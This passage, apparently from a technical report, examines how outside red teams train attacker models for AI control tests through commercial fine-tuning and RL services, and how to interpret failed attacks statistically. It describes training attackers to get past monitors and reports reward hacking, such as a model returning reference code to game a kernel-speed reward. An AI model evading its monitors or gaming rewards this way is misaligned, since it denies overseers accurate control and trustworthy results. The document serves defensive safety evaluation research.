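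The scores ranged from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Illicit advice, probably the category nearest to a red team's cyber work, scored 0.747. The scores suggest that some kinds of harmful text are much harder to classify than others, but they can't be converted into a rate of wrongly blocked jobs, which would depend on the threshold OpenAI chose and the files customers submit. The complaints about the public moderation service also suggest that OpenAI uses something different, or stricter, for fine-tuning.

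None of the four companies documents a standing exemption that would let a safety researcher skip the checks on a fine-tuning job. OpenAI comes closest, since it may grant "specific partners" case-by-case exceptions to its usage policies after considering who they are, what they propose, and what safeguards they have. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. OpenAI's example is national security work rather than safety research. It is also unclear from the policy whether an exception would turn off the automated checks, so a team could get permission for its project and still have its file refused.

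Google may make exceptions to its policy on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Google also mentions journalistic and academic uses in its announcement of the policy. This is the clearest recognition of research in any of the published rules, but the policy does not describe how to apply for an exception.

Amazon lets organisations with approved business uses adjust moderation settings for its own Nova models in four areas: safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. They apply through their account manager and can't change the controls that protect children and privacy (AWS, *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings*, 2025). The announcement covers processing and generating sensitive content but doesn't mention training data. Ayala's experience at Microsoft suggests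 that permission to process and generate such content may not extend to training on it.

A provider could instead offer approved evaluators unfiltered fine-tuning, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, but none of these companies advertises it.

### Why the provider's verdict is weak evidence

A provider's refusal doesn't show that a project is dangerous. The provider may have found forbidden material, but it may also have misjudged harmless data or reacted to violent text in a file meant for a violence classifier. The checks cover the data and the model's answers, but the danger of a control experiment also depends on who can use the attacker model and whether it can reach real systems. OpenAI's sample job request includes nothing about the experiment's purpose or containment.

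Acceptance is also poor evidence that a model is safe. The model may have a harmful behaviour that the published categories don't cover or the test prompts didn't elicit. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, a paper by Davies, Winsor and colleagues with co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, finds that checks that judge samples one at a time are fundamentally limited in the misuse they can prevent. A team whose attacker model passes the checks should therefore contain it as carefully as if no provider had checked it.

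Passing or failing the documented checks also doesn't show whether a model will be useful to a red team, because the checks don't measure whether it can complete a long attack task or defeat a safeguard. Refusals can still affect the research by removing some kinds of attack from the training data. A red team should publish a list of the refused files with its results, so that readers know which attacks it couldn't train.

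## What is missing without reinforcement learning?

A red team with only supervised fine-tuning can train a model only on attacks it can already write or collect. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains on scored attempts instead, so it can improve a model at a task that nobody can demonstrate well. Of the closed models compared earlier, only o4-mini and GPT-5 on Microsoft's platform still accept reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), and Microsoft offers it for GPT-5 by invitation only.

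### Learning from scores

Microsoft illustrates RFT with a number puzzle. The model has to replace the question marks in

1 ? 2 ? 3 ? 4 ? 5 ? 6 ? 7 ? 8 ? 9 = 100

with arithmetic signs. Microsoft's solution adds the numbers from 1 to 7, then adds 8 × 9. Another solution, which isn't in the example, is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 × 8 + 9. Supervised training would teach the model to copy Microsoft's. A program that works out the arithmetic would give full marks to either, so if the model stumbled on the other solution during RL, training would make that one more likely too, although nobody had demonstrated it.

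RL also gives a model practice with its own mistakes. Example answers show what to do in situations an expert reached, so they offer little help once the model makes an error the expert wouldn't have made. In RL, the model trains on its own attempts, including those that start badly and recover. AliciaFrame (2025), in *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025*, lists error recovery and multi-step planning among the behaviours that are hard to teach with demonstrations alone.

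*Agent Reinforcement Fine Tuning* (Hang and Zhou, 2025), by two members of OpenAI's fine-tuning team, describes how Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, trained a model to decide which files to edit in response to a request. The training data paired requests with the files that users had changed. The reward was the F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most of the right files and few wrong ones. Training on about 100 examples raised performance by five points, and 1,000 examples raised it by ten. The model also learned to run many searches at once, so it needed four steps instead of eight to ten. OpenAI sells this service and selected the customers it described, but the case shows a model improving its method when the data contained only the correct results.

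Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the average score over all the answers the model might give:

J(θ) = Σ_y p(y | x; θ) r(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is a possible answer, r(x, y) is its score, and p(y | x; θ) is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives that answer. If a correct solution scores 1, anything else scores 0, and the model solves the puzzle in 20% of attempts, then J is 0.2.

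Nobody can list every possible answer, so training estimates from samples how to improve J. The policy-gradient formula makes this possible:

∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log p(y | x; θ) ]

E is the average over answers that the model itself produces, and ∇ log p(y | x; θ) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make answer y more likely. The reward for each sampled answer determines how far the parameters move in that answer's direction. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of gradient, but the answers come from the customer's file and the training has no measure of how well they worked.

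The formula contains the reward but not its gradient, so the reward can come from anything that returns a number, including a live computer system whose workings nobody could write as an equation.

Training usually replaces the raw reward with an advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. In the RL scripts that accompany *Loss Functions*, part of the documentation for Thinking Machines' Tinker service, the baseline is the average score of a group of attempts at the same prompt. If 4 of 16 attempts solve the puzzle, the average is 0.25. Each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, so training makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. If all 16 attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

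### DPO, between imitation and RL

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. The standard loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺ | x; θ) / p(y⁺ | x; θ₀) ) − log( p(y⁻ | x; θ) / p(y⁻ | x; θ₀) ) ] )

The preferred answer is y⁺ and the other is y⁻. The parameters before training are θ₀, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The bracket measures how far training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's. It starts at zero, where the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the loss falls to about 0.63 with β = 0.1, or to 0.22 with β = 1. With a larger β, a smaller change is therefore enough to reach the same loss, which keeps the model closer to the original.

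Like RL, DPO uses bad answers as well as good ones, because its loss pushes down the probability of the bad answer relative to the good one. But ordinary DPO trains on a fixed file, as supervised fine-tuning does, so the model never tries anything new during the job. The loss also doesn't account for how much better the preferred answer was. InfoQ (2025), covering a conference talk, described RFT as the better choice when the model has to discover a strategy over a longer series of actions.

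A team that has only SFT and DPO could approximate RL by running DPO repeatedly. It samples attempts from the model, scores them on its own computers, pairs good attempts with bad ones, and submits a DPO job. It then samples from the tuned model and repeats. After the first round, the pairs can include behaviour that the original model hardly ever showed. The team can also score attempts with any software, which RFT often doesn't allow. This process is slow because every round is a separate job that has to queue and pass the provider's safety checks. A team might complete a handful of rounds, while an RL run makes hundreds of updates. Still, existing GPT-4.1 customers could do this while training remains open, and it would probably get them further than a single round of imitation.

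### What happens in an RFT job

An RFT training file looks like a supervised one, except that each conversation ends with the user's message instead of the model's answer. A separate field, hidden from the model, can hold a reference answer or other information for the grader. OpenAI recommended starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples and accepted up to 50,000.

The service takes a batch of prompts and has the model answer each one several times. The grader scores every answer, and a policy-gradient update adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The service then repeats the process on the next batch with the updated model. At intervals it tests the model on separate validation prompts. OpenAI's service saved a checkpoint at each test and kept the three with the highest average reward, whereas a supervised job keeps the latest three. Customers could also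 pause a job, examine the partly trained model and resume.

In a sample record from OpenAI, one step of a 20-step job scored about 500 answers and took just over 12 minutes. At that pace, the whole job would have taken about four hours. The average reward at that step was 0.42 on the training prompts and 0.68 on the validation prompts, but these figures aren't directly comparable because each training step uses a different batch.

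Customers control training mainly through the grader. Microsoft accepts one grader per job, but it can be a multigrader, which combines several scores with a fixed arithmetic formula.

| Grader | How it scores an answer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| String check | 1 if the text passes a simple match with a reference, otherwise 0 | Misses correct answers in another form |
| Text similarity | By closeness to a reference text | Rewards resemblance, even if the answer is wrong |
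| Model grader | Another language model follows written instructions | Customers choose from a short list of models |
| Python grader | The customer's program returns a number | No network access, two minutes, 2 GB of memory |
| Multigrader | Arithmetic on the other scores | Can't contain another multigrader |
| Endpoint grader | The customer's own server returns a number | Private preview |

For the number puzzle, a string check against Microsoft's solution would wrongly give the other solution zero, but a short Python grader would accept both. The restrictions on Python graders matter more for realistic tasks. According to OpenAI's *Graders*, a Python grader could use only certain software packages, and its code had to fit within 256 kB. It could check that an answer is valid code or run a brief calculation, but it couldn't contact a server or run a test suite that takes ten minutes.

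These graders usually can't do what control evaluations need, because an attacker's success depends on how a set of safeguards responds, and the safeguards may include a large model. A Python grader can't load or query such a model. A model grader might roughly stand in for the safeguards, but an attacker trained against it might do worse against the real ones.

Microsoft also pauses an RFT job when its total cost, including grading, reaches $5,000. The customer can then use the latest checkpoint or resume the job with no further cost limit. The pause therefore protects customers from surprise bills without capping training, although a small research group may treat it as a cap.

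### When every attempt fails

OpenAI warned that RFT can't improve a model that has a 0% success rate on a task, because training works by choosing the best of the model's own answers, and no answer is best if they all score zero.

A success rate slightly above zero is nearly as bad. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

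1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model succeeds on 0.1% of its attempts at a prompt, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. A team that trained on 100 such prompts would pay for 1,600 attempts and could expect fewer than two of the prompts to produce any success to learn from.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 16 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
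|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 693 |
| 1% | 15% | 69 |
| 5% | 56% | 14 |
| 20% | 97% | 4 |

More attempts per prompt help but cost more, and Microsoft has a setting that increases the compute used for exploration. The team can also improve the instructions or begin with easier tasks, such as puzzles with four numbers instead of nine. It can't first train o4-mini or GPT-5 on example answers, because Microsoft offers only RFT for those models.

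The usual remedy is to give partial credit. If a puzzle answer that comes to 98 scores higher than one that comes to 12 because it is closer to the target, the model can learn even from failed attempts. Microsoft (2026) advises customers to avoid rewards that are too sparse or too uniform, and Hang and Zhou recommend continuous scores over pass-or-fail ones.

But partial credit can lead a model to improve the wrong things. Hang and Zhou report that Cosine, another maker of coding agents, first gave its model points for trying things out, and the model improved its coding style and tone instead of its results. Cosine then rewarded only code that passed the tests. Successes became rare, so Cosine increased the batch size and computing power until enough attempts succeeded. This was possible because GPT-5 already solved some of the tasks. A weaker model might have solved none, and so had nothing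 to learn from under the stricter reward.

RFT can also lead to reward hacking. One of OpenAI's customers trained GPT-5 to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and rewarded it for how fast they ran. The model found seven ways to cheat, such as returning the reference code it was supposed to improve on. The customer discovered these by reading the attempts, then added checks that gave a zero to any attempt that used one. A red team would also have to read its attacker's attempts, because a rising reward might only mean that the attacker had found a gap in the grader.

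### Long tasks in a live environment

Successes are rarer on agentic tasks because an agent can go wrong at many points. If a task needs k actions and the model gets each one right with probability s, the chance of completing it is sᵏ. A model that is right 95% of the time completes a 50-action task in about 8% of attempts and a 135-action task in 0.1%. The formula underestimates the success rate when an agent can notice and repair its errors. Tasks of this length are now ordinary. Nvidia's *Kimi-K2-Thinking*, which describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, claims stable tool use over 200 to 300 consecutive calls.

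A single score at the end also doesn't show which action mattered. The simplest policy gradient applies the same advantage to the whole attempt, so a failed attempt discourages 134 good actions as well as the bad one. These errors average out over many attempts, but long attempts are expensive to run.

The environment also has to respond during training. An agent that opens a file must receive the file's contents before it can decide what to do next. OpenAI's public RFT guide explained how to list the tools a model could call and how to score the contents of its calls, but it described no way to run the tools and return the results. This setup can train a model to choose a sensible next action, but not to carry out a long plan and adjust it along the way.

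OpenAI and Microsoft have both offered a fuller version to selected customers. Hang and Zhou explain that the model can call tools on the customer's servers during training, and that the customer's server also scores each finished attempt. They say this was the first time OpenAI let models interact with the outside world during training. Each attempt's tool calls and final answer carry the same identifier, so the customer can score what the model did to the environment as well as what it wrote. Customers had to apply through their OpenAI account director.

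Microsoft announced its version, agentic RFT, at its Ignite 2025 conference as a private preview for o4-mini and GPT-5. *Agentic Reinforcement fine-tuning*, Microsoft's draft guide for preview customers from early 2026, gives the practical limits. A tool has up to 10 minutes to respond and can return up to 1 MB. The customer's server should be able to handle 50 requests per second. Microsoft retries a failing tool three times, then discards the attempt. Each customer can run one training job at a time, and the $5,000 pause doesn't apply. Preview customers also can't get approval for modified content filters, which could be a problem for a red team.

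The sample job in the guide sets a maximum of 10 steps per attempt. The guide doesn't say whether customers can raise this limit. If they can't, the service would suit short searches but not the tasks of several hundred actions that coding agents now attempt.

These time and size limits are more generous than those on a Python grader, and the model can act in a realistic environment, but the customer has to build it. Cognition started a separate virtual machine for every attempt so that the attempts couldn't interfere with one another. A training run the size of OpenAI's sample job, with 20 steps of 500 answers, would involve 10,000 attempts. If each occupied a machine for half an hour, the customer would need 5,000 machine-hours.

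Microsoft's advice shows how much depends on the environment's design. In its example, an assistant decides when to escalate a problem to a colleague. If its only tool is for escalating, the model can't learn when escalation makes sense, so it also needs a tool that checks whether anyone is available.

### Reasoning that the customer can't see

OpenAI hides the reasoning, or chain of thought, that o4-mini and GPT-5 generate before they answer. Its sample RFT record lists an average of about 3,376 tokens per answer and 3,330 reasoning tokens. If the first figure includes the second, as it seems to, the customer could see roughly 46 tokens per answer, or 1.4% of the model's output.

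RFT does change the hidden reasoning, because when an answer scores well, the update reinforces the reasoning that led to it. But the customer can influence that reasoning only through the score of the final answer. The file format has no place for example reasoning, since each record ends with the user's message. As far as the documentation shows, the grader can't assess the reasoning either, because the fields OpenAI lists for graders cover the answer's text, its tool calls and any audio, but not the chain of thought. The training reports give only the number of reasoning tokens.

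An RFT customer can grade only the model's final answer, not its reasoning, and so can't show the model how to think about a problem. If the model reaches a correct answer by faulty reasoning, training reinforces that reasoning. For this reason, OpenAI's guide recommended tasks whose answers are hard to guess, such as open questions instead of multiple-choice ones.

Hidden reasoning also makes a failed attempt harder to explain. Charnock and colleagues suggest reading a model's reasoning to tell a refusal from a lack of ability, but an RFT customer can't see that reasoning. If a model's reward on the puzzles stops rising at 0.6, the model might have reached the limit of its arithmetic or learned to give up early on the harder puzzles. A drop in reasoning tokens would hint at the second explanation, but OpenAI points out that a model may also learn to get the same reward with less reasoning.

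The other closed services don't solve the problem. GPT-4.1 has no hidden reasoning, so a customer can put worked steps in the example answers and teach the model to write them out, but it is still an ordinary model imitating the style of a reasoning model. Google's supervised tuning leaves out the thinking process. A red team that wants to shape how its attacker plans has to use an open-weight model.

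### Tinker's basic operations

Tinker lets the customer write the training algorithm while Thinking Machines runs the heavy computation, whereas in RFT the customer uploads data and a grader and the provider runs its own algorithm. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy estimated that Tinker preserves about 90% of the customer's control over the algorithm and removes about 90% of the infrastructure trouble.

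Thinking Machines' *Tinker* describes four main operations:

- `sample` produces text from the current model.
- `forward_backward` takes data and a loss, then computes the gradients.
- `optim_step` uses the gradients to update the model.
- `save_state` stores a checkpoint.

The customer calls these from a Python program on an ordinary computer. To train a model on the number puzzle, the program would request 16 attempts, check the arithmetic and compute the advantages. It would then send the attempts back through `forward_backward`, call `optim_step`, and sample again from the updated model. The check runs on the customer's side, so it could take two minutes or two days and could use the network. For a task with tools, the customer's program also reads each tool call, carries it out, and adds the result to the text before asking the model to continue.

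The model that produced an attempt in this loop may differ slightly from the model now learning from it, and this difference would bias the policy gradient. One built-in loss corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by p/q, where p is the probability the learning model gives the text and q is the probability the text had when the attempt was sampled. Another built-in loss, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits how far one batch can push the model. Suppose a token from a successful attempt had a probability of 0.10 when the model produced it. With the 20% limit in Thinking Machines' documentation, the batch stops pushing that token's probability up once it reaches 0.12.

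Customers can also write their own loss, as long as it is a function of the probabilities the model gives to tokens. Thinking Machines says this can take up to three times as long as a built-in loss. The quince group could use a custom loss to penalise drift from the original model on ordinary questions, which the closed services don't allow. The group could also use one to implement DPO with the formula above.

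Thinking Machines' current reference, *TrainingClient*, includes an operation that exports the trained weights in a standard format. A red team can therefore keep its attacker after the service changes and study the model's internal activity on other hardware. The team can also read the reasoning of open-weight reasoning models, and train on it directly, with models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, both listed in Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup*.

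| | Public RFT | Agentic RFT preview | Tinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | o4-mini, GPT-5 | o4-mini, GPT-5 | Open-weight models |
| Tools run during training | Not in the public guides | Yes, on the customer's servers | Yes, in the customer's program |
| Scoring | Provider's graders | Customer's server | Any code |
| Training algorithm | Provider's | Provider's | Customer's choice |
| Reasoning text available | None documented | None documented | Yes |
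| Trained weights | Provider keeps them | Provider keeps them | Customer can download them |

Tinker trains only LoRA adapters. Thinking Machines believes these match full fine-tuning in many important cases, especially in RL. This is plausible, since RL's one score per attempt gives the adapter far less information to store than a full example answer does, but the company has an interest in the conclusion. Customers who want to change all the weights can use Together AI, whose *API Reference* lists the same basic operations for both LoRA and full-weight training.

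The models are the larger limitation. Willison, a software developer, quotes Thinking Machines on his blog as saying that its model Inkling isn't the strongest available, open or closed. As with any open-weight substitute, better training may not make up for starting with a weaker model.

### Could a developer offer this without handing over the weights?

Tinker's design does not require an open model, because the customer's program sends text and receives probabilities while the weights can stay on the provider's servers. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* discusses what this could mean for closed models. Redwood, a nonprofit that works on AI control, had early access to Tinker in exchange for bug reports.

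Redwood's argument is about a company's own staff. Redwood guesses that 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at frontier developers run their programs on machines that can read the weights. Any of them could copy the weights, or train and use a model without leaving a record. Most of them don't need this access, because an interface like Tinker's supports supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the usual RL algorithms without exposing the weights. Redwood thinks such an interface would be enough for most research at these companies, perhaps the vast majority. Some of the rest, such as work on making models run faster, can use small or early models that would do little harm if stolen.

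Research on a model's internals is the main exception, because it needs the activations of the capable model itself. Redwood also concedes that the interface might waste computing power, since every step involves messages over a network. But a provider that trains only LoRA adapters can save some of that power by processing many users' requests together.

If a company can let its own researchers train a model without trusting them with the weights, it could in principle let an outside red team do the same. This would largely remove the technical obstacle to outsiders doing serious RL, which is that the company would have to hand over the weights. Outsiders might still be harder to trust than employees, whom the company can vet and dismiss.

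Misuse remains the harder objection. Somebody could use such an interface to train a dangerous model while appearing to do something harmless, and Redwood says it is unclear whether a provider can prevent or detect this. RL makes checking harder because the model generates its training data during the job, whereas a provider can inspect a supervised training file before the job starts. With Tinker's design, the scoring also happens on the customer's computer. The provider would have to check the model's attempts as they arrived or test the model afterwards, and either way it might not know what the customer was rewarding.

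## What does a control test show if its attacker was weaker than it could have been?

An outside red team that can't train a current model with reinforcement learning has to test the safeguards with a weaker attacker. A successful attack still proves the safeguards have a weakness, but a failed one shows only how they perform against that attacker.

Even a successful attack needs checking, because the attacker may have exploited a fault in the scoring. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR discounted successes that came from reward hacking. But once a red team has confirmed that real harm got through, a single success is enough to establish the weakness.

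### What 100 failed attacks establish

Suppose an attacker makes 100 independent attempts and none succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For n attempts, it is

p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 100 attempts, the bound is 2.95%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of attempts and gives 3%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note for medical researchers, points out that the full formula also works at other confidence levels. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives a 99% bound of 4.5%. The textbook interval based on the normal distribution is useless here because its width is zero when there are no successes. For small AI evaluations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals or other methods suited to small samples.

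Now suppose that reinforcement learning would have produced an attacker that succeeds 15% of the time (an invented figure). This doesn't conflict with the 3% bound, because the two figures describe different attackers. If the team had tested the better attacker, the chance of 100 failures in a row would have been 0.85¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 11 million. Running the weaker attacker another 900 times without a success would lower the bound on its success rate to 0.3%, but the better attacker would still succeed 15% of the time.

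Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate tied to a particular threat model, which includes the attacker's resources. They separate the sampling error in that estimate, which more runs reduce, from the error of measuring the wrong thing, which more runs can't fix. The paper covers prompting attacks and leaves out fine-tuning, which needs a different formal setup, but the distinction applies to both.

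Drug trials have a similar problem. A trial with no recorded side effects doesn't prove the drug has none, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The equivalent question for a red team is how good its attacker was.

Even the 3% bound is too low if the attempts weren't independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that if testers adjust each attempt based on the last one, the whole campaign counts as one trial. A red team should therefore finish improving its attacker before the test, then run the final version unchanged on new tasks.

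Repeated runs on the same task also tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction estimates how many independent runs they are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same task. With 10 runs on each of 10 tasks and a correlation of 0.1, the 100 runs are equivalent to about 53 independent runs, and the upper bound rises to between 5% and 6%. Kaur treats this kind of substitution as an approximation and recommends modeling the dependence statistically to get a formal interval. If every run failed, the team can't estimate ρ from the test, so it has to assume a cautious value.

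All 100 runs also come from one trained model. Training again with a different seed might produce a better attacker, and the bound doesn't cover that possibility.

### Which way each error pushes the result

Building the attacker on an older base model usually makes the safeguards look better than they are. An attacker built on GPT-4.1 will probably plan less well than one built on a current flagship and make more mistakes that a monitor can notice. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) compared more than 600 attacker-target pairs and found that attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Those attackers tried to make the target model break its own rules, so the pattern may differ for a monitor that reads an agent's work. Still, a team should be cautious about a good result if its monitor is a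 much newer model than its attacker.

Refusing a dataset also tends to make the test overstate safety. A real adversary would use whichever kind of attack works best, so losing one kind can matter more than its share of the training data suggests. Suppose four permitted kinds of attack each succeed 2% of the time, and a fifth, whose training file the provider refused, would have succeeded 15% of the time. The team would measure a worst case of 2%. Training on the permitted kinds may not make up for the missing one, since Taylor and colleagues couldn't recover a hidden ability with examples from other tasks.

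Training the attacker only by imitation also makes the safeguards look better, because the attacker has copied examples without practising against the safeguards. But if experts with inside knowledge of the safeguards wrote the examples, the attacker might use methods that a real misbehaving model wouldn't have found, which would make the safeguards look worse than they are.

Damage from tuning also usually makes the safeguards look better than they are, because an attacker that does its assigned work badly attracts attention. But it can make them look worse if the evaluation counts every security flaw in the finished code as a successful attack. An attacker that codes carelessly after tuning will introduce some flaws by accident, and a monitor that looks for signs of intent might miss them. The team can estimate how many of these flaws are accidental by training a second model on honest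 work with the same settings and counting its flaws.

These errors can compound, so several moderate handicaps could hide a serious weakness. As a made-up example, if each of the four halved the attacker's success rate, an attacker that should succeed 15% of the time would succeed only 0.9% of the time and would have a 39% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

An attacker can also be unrealistically strong. If it trains on thousands of attempts against the exact safeguards and sees its score after each one, it gets practice that a deployed model might never have. OpenAI warns that testers with too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is. But *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) defends testing AI models under harsher conditions than they will face in use, comparing this to designing buildings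 for several times the expected load. An overly strong attacker is reasonable if the developer wants a safety margin, but its success rate isn't a forecast of the rate in deployment.

### Can anyone measure the gap?

Nobody can observe the strongest possible attacker, but a team can compare its attacker with less restricted ones. For example, it could build three attackers from the same open-weight model and test them against the same safeguards on the same tasks. It could prompt the first without training it, and train the second under the limits of a commercial service, using a small adapter and no data the service would refuse. It could train the third with reinforcement learning and full control of the weights.

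Suppose the copy trained under the service's limits succeeds in 5 runs out of 100 and the copy trained with reinforcement learning succeeds in 15. The estimated gap is 10 percentage points, but a 95% interval suited to small counts runs from about 2 to 19 points. The team would need several hundred runs of each copy to estimate the gap precisely. The gap could also differ for a closed model, which might already be better at the attack or learn it faster.

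The team should measure general ability alongside attack success, so it can tell a lack of attack skill from damage caused by training. *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for comparing fine-tuning attacks, scores both harmful behaviour and performance on ordinary benchmarks. Taylor and colleagues limited damage in their auditing game by requiring that their honest models score no more than five percentage points below the originals on any task in the game. A red team could set a similar limit for its attacker.

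The closest published comparisons of access levels concern hidden knowledge and abilities, not control. Che and colleagues took 65 versions of a small Llama model that researchers had trained to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology, and tried to recover that knowledge with five attacks that changed only the model's input and six that altered the model itself. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 versions. It also matched or beat a separate input attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them. Evaluators who could only send inputs would therefore usually have underestimated what the models still knew.

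This is good evidence that training access can change an evaluation's result, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be in a control test. All 65 versions came from one eight-billion-parameter model, and the researchers had the weights. Recovering suppressed knowledge is also probably easier than teaching a model to attack safeguards that are new to it.

Taylor and colleagues' auditing game also compared access levels, and the investigators did slightly better once they could train the models. But by then they had studied the models and been given extra time, so training access may not explain the whole improvement. The researchers say they can't give statistical guarantees because they had few models and only one team of investigators.

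More access to a model doesn't always produce better results. In one setting in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), methods that read a model's internals beat a plain baseline but did worse than the best method that used only its outputs. In an earlier draft of the paper, the choice of training data made internal methods unrealistically effective on one of the test models, and the researchers changed the data. A measured gap between access levels can therefore depend partly on how researchers built the test models.

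A red team can also look for signs that its attacker needed more training by plotting the attacker's success against the number of training examples or rounds. If success is still rising at the largest amount the team used, the final score is a lower bound, and OpenAI says evaluators should describe such scores that way. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, raising the test-time budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million.

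An attacker whose performance levels off with more fine-tuning may still be weaker than it could be. Training on weak examples can cause an early plateau, as it did for Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models, and reinforcement learning might still improve the attacker substantially.

The developer could measure the gap most directly by repeating the test with full access, training the best attacker it can and running it on the same tasks against the same safeguards. It would benefit from finding little difference between the two attackers' success rates, so it should commit to a training budget beforehand. The outside team could keep the final tasks secret until training ends, then score the runs itself. If the developer's attacker succeeded in 15% of runs and the outside team's in none, readers would have good reason to distrust similar tests in which an outside team's attacker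 never succeeded. The comparison would need repeating for new models, since the difference may change.

### Testing the attacker on safeguards with a known hole

An easier check is whether the attacker can beat safeguards that should fail. Kaur recommends a positive control, which in her setting means trying a test on a reference model known to have the capability in question. In a control evaluation, the team could instead deliberately weaken the safeguards, for example by switching one off. If the attacker still rarely gets through, its failure against the full safeguards is only weak evidence that they work.

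Kaur's formula for the strength of this evidence carries over if the two hypotheses concern the safeguards:

Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

The attacker's success rate is q₁ if the safeguards have a hole and q₀ if they are sound. Observing n independent failed attacks multiplies the odds that a hole exists by Λ.

Suppose, using invented rates, that the attacker beats sound safeguards 1% of the time. If it beats safeguards weakened with a planted hole 15% of the time, 100 failed attacks on the safeguards being tested divide the odds that they have a hole by about 4 million. If it beats the weakened safeguards only 2% of the time, the same 100 failures divide the odds by 2.8. The 4 million figure assumes that any real hole would be as easy to exploit as the planted one, so the team should try several weakened versions, including some with subtle holes.

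### Repeating the test after the attacker has gone

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility as well as validity, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A control test that uses a fine-tuned closed model can no longer be reproduced once the provider retires the base model.

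With complete records of the attacker's runs, another group could reuse part of the test. If a safeguard only reads what the attacker did and raises an alarm, the group can run a new version of it on the saved records. But if a safeguard blocks an action or asks the attacker to try again, the attacker's next step depends on that response, so the group can't learn from the records how the attacker would have reacted to a different safeguard.

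The team can prepare for this while the service is still open. Training the attacker with several seeds and testing each version would show later readers how much the result depended on luck. Testing an open-weight attacker on the same tasks would give other groups a reference point they can still run after the service closes. If that attacker later does better against revised safeguards, the revision probably weakened them.

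### What the provider saw before the test

Outside tests are valuable partly because companies otherwise judge their own work. In a keynote covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, warned that companies produce biased evaluations when they "write their own tests". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also lists independence of method as one benefit of outside assessment.

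A fine-tuning service weakens this independence when the provider's own safeguards are under test, because the provider could adjust its monitor to recognise the uploaded attacks. This could happen without bad intent if the uploaded files entered a general collection of misuse examples. The safeguards would then do well against the uploaded attacks without getting better at stopping others.

The provider could freeze its safeguards before the red team uploads anything and give the team a cryptographic hash of the safeguard files, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters them. The provider could also let only a clean team see the training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a clean team as staff who can see confidential information but stay out of competitive decisions. Here, they would also have to stay out of work on the safeguards.

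The red team can look for signs of leakage by withholding one family of attacks from the provider. It could train an open-weight attacker on both the uploaded and the withheld attacks, then compare how often the safeguards catch each kind. A much higher catch rate for the uploaded attacks would suggest leakage, although those attacks might be easier to detect. Repeating the comparison on a version of the safeguards from before the upload would help separate the two explanations.

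### What an outside report should disclose

Kaur reviewed nine public documents about frontier models and found only one safety result that gave the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials. A control report needs both numbers, along with enough detail for readers to judge how strong the attacker was.

| What to disclose about the attacker | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Exact base model and release date, and the model it stands in for | To judge how far it lags behind |
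| Training method, settings, seeds and total effort | To see which methods the team didn't try |
| Number and source of the training examples | To judge whether imitation limited the attacker |
| Files that the provider refused | To identify attacks missing from the test |
| General ability before and after training | To detect damage from tuning |
| Numbers of tasks, runs, successes and refusals | To calculate the bound and check independence |
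| Success at each level of training effort | To see whether the attacker was still improving |
| Success against deliberately weakened safeguards | To judge how much a failed attack means |
| What the provider saw, and when | To assess independence |
| Which models and records survive, and who can use them | To know whether others can repeat the test |

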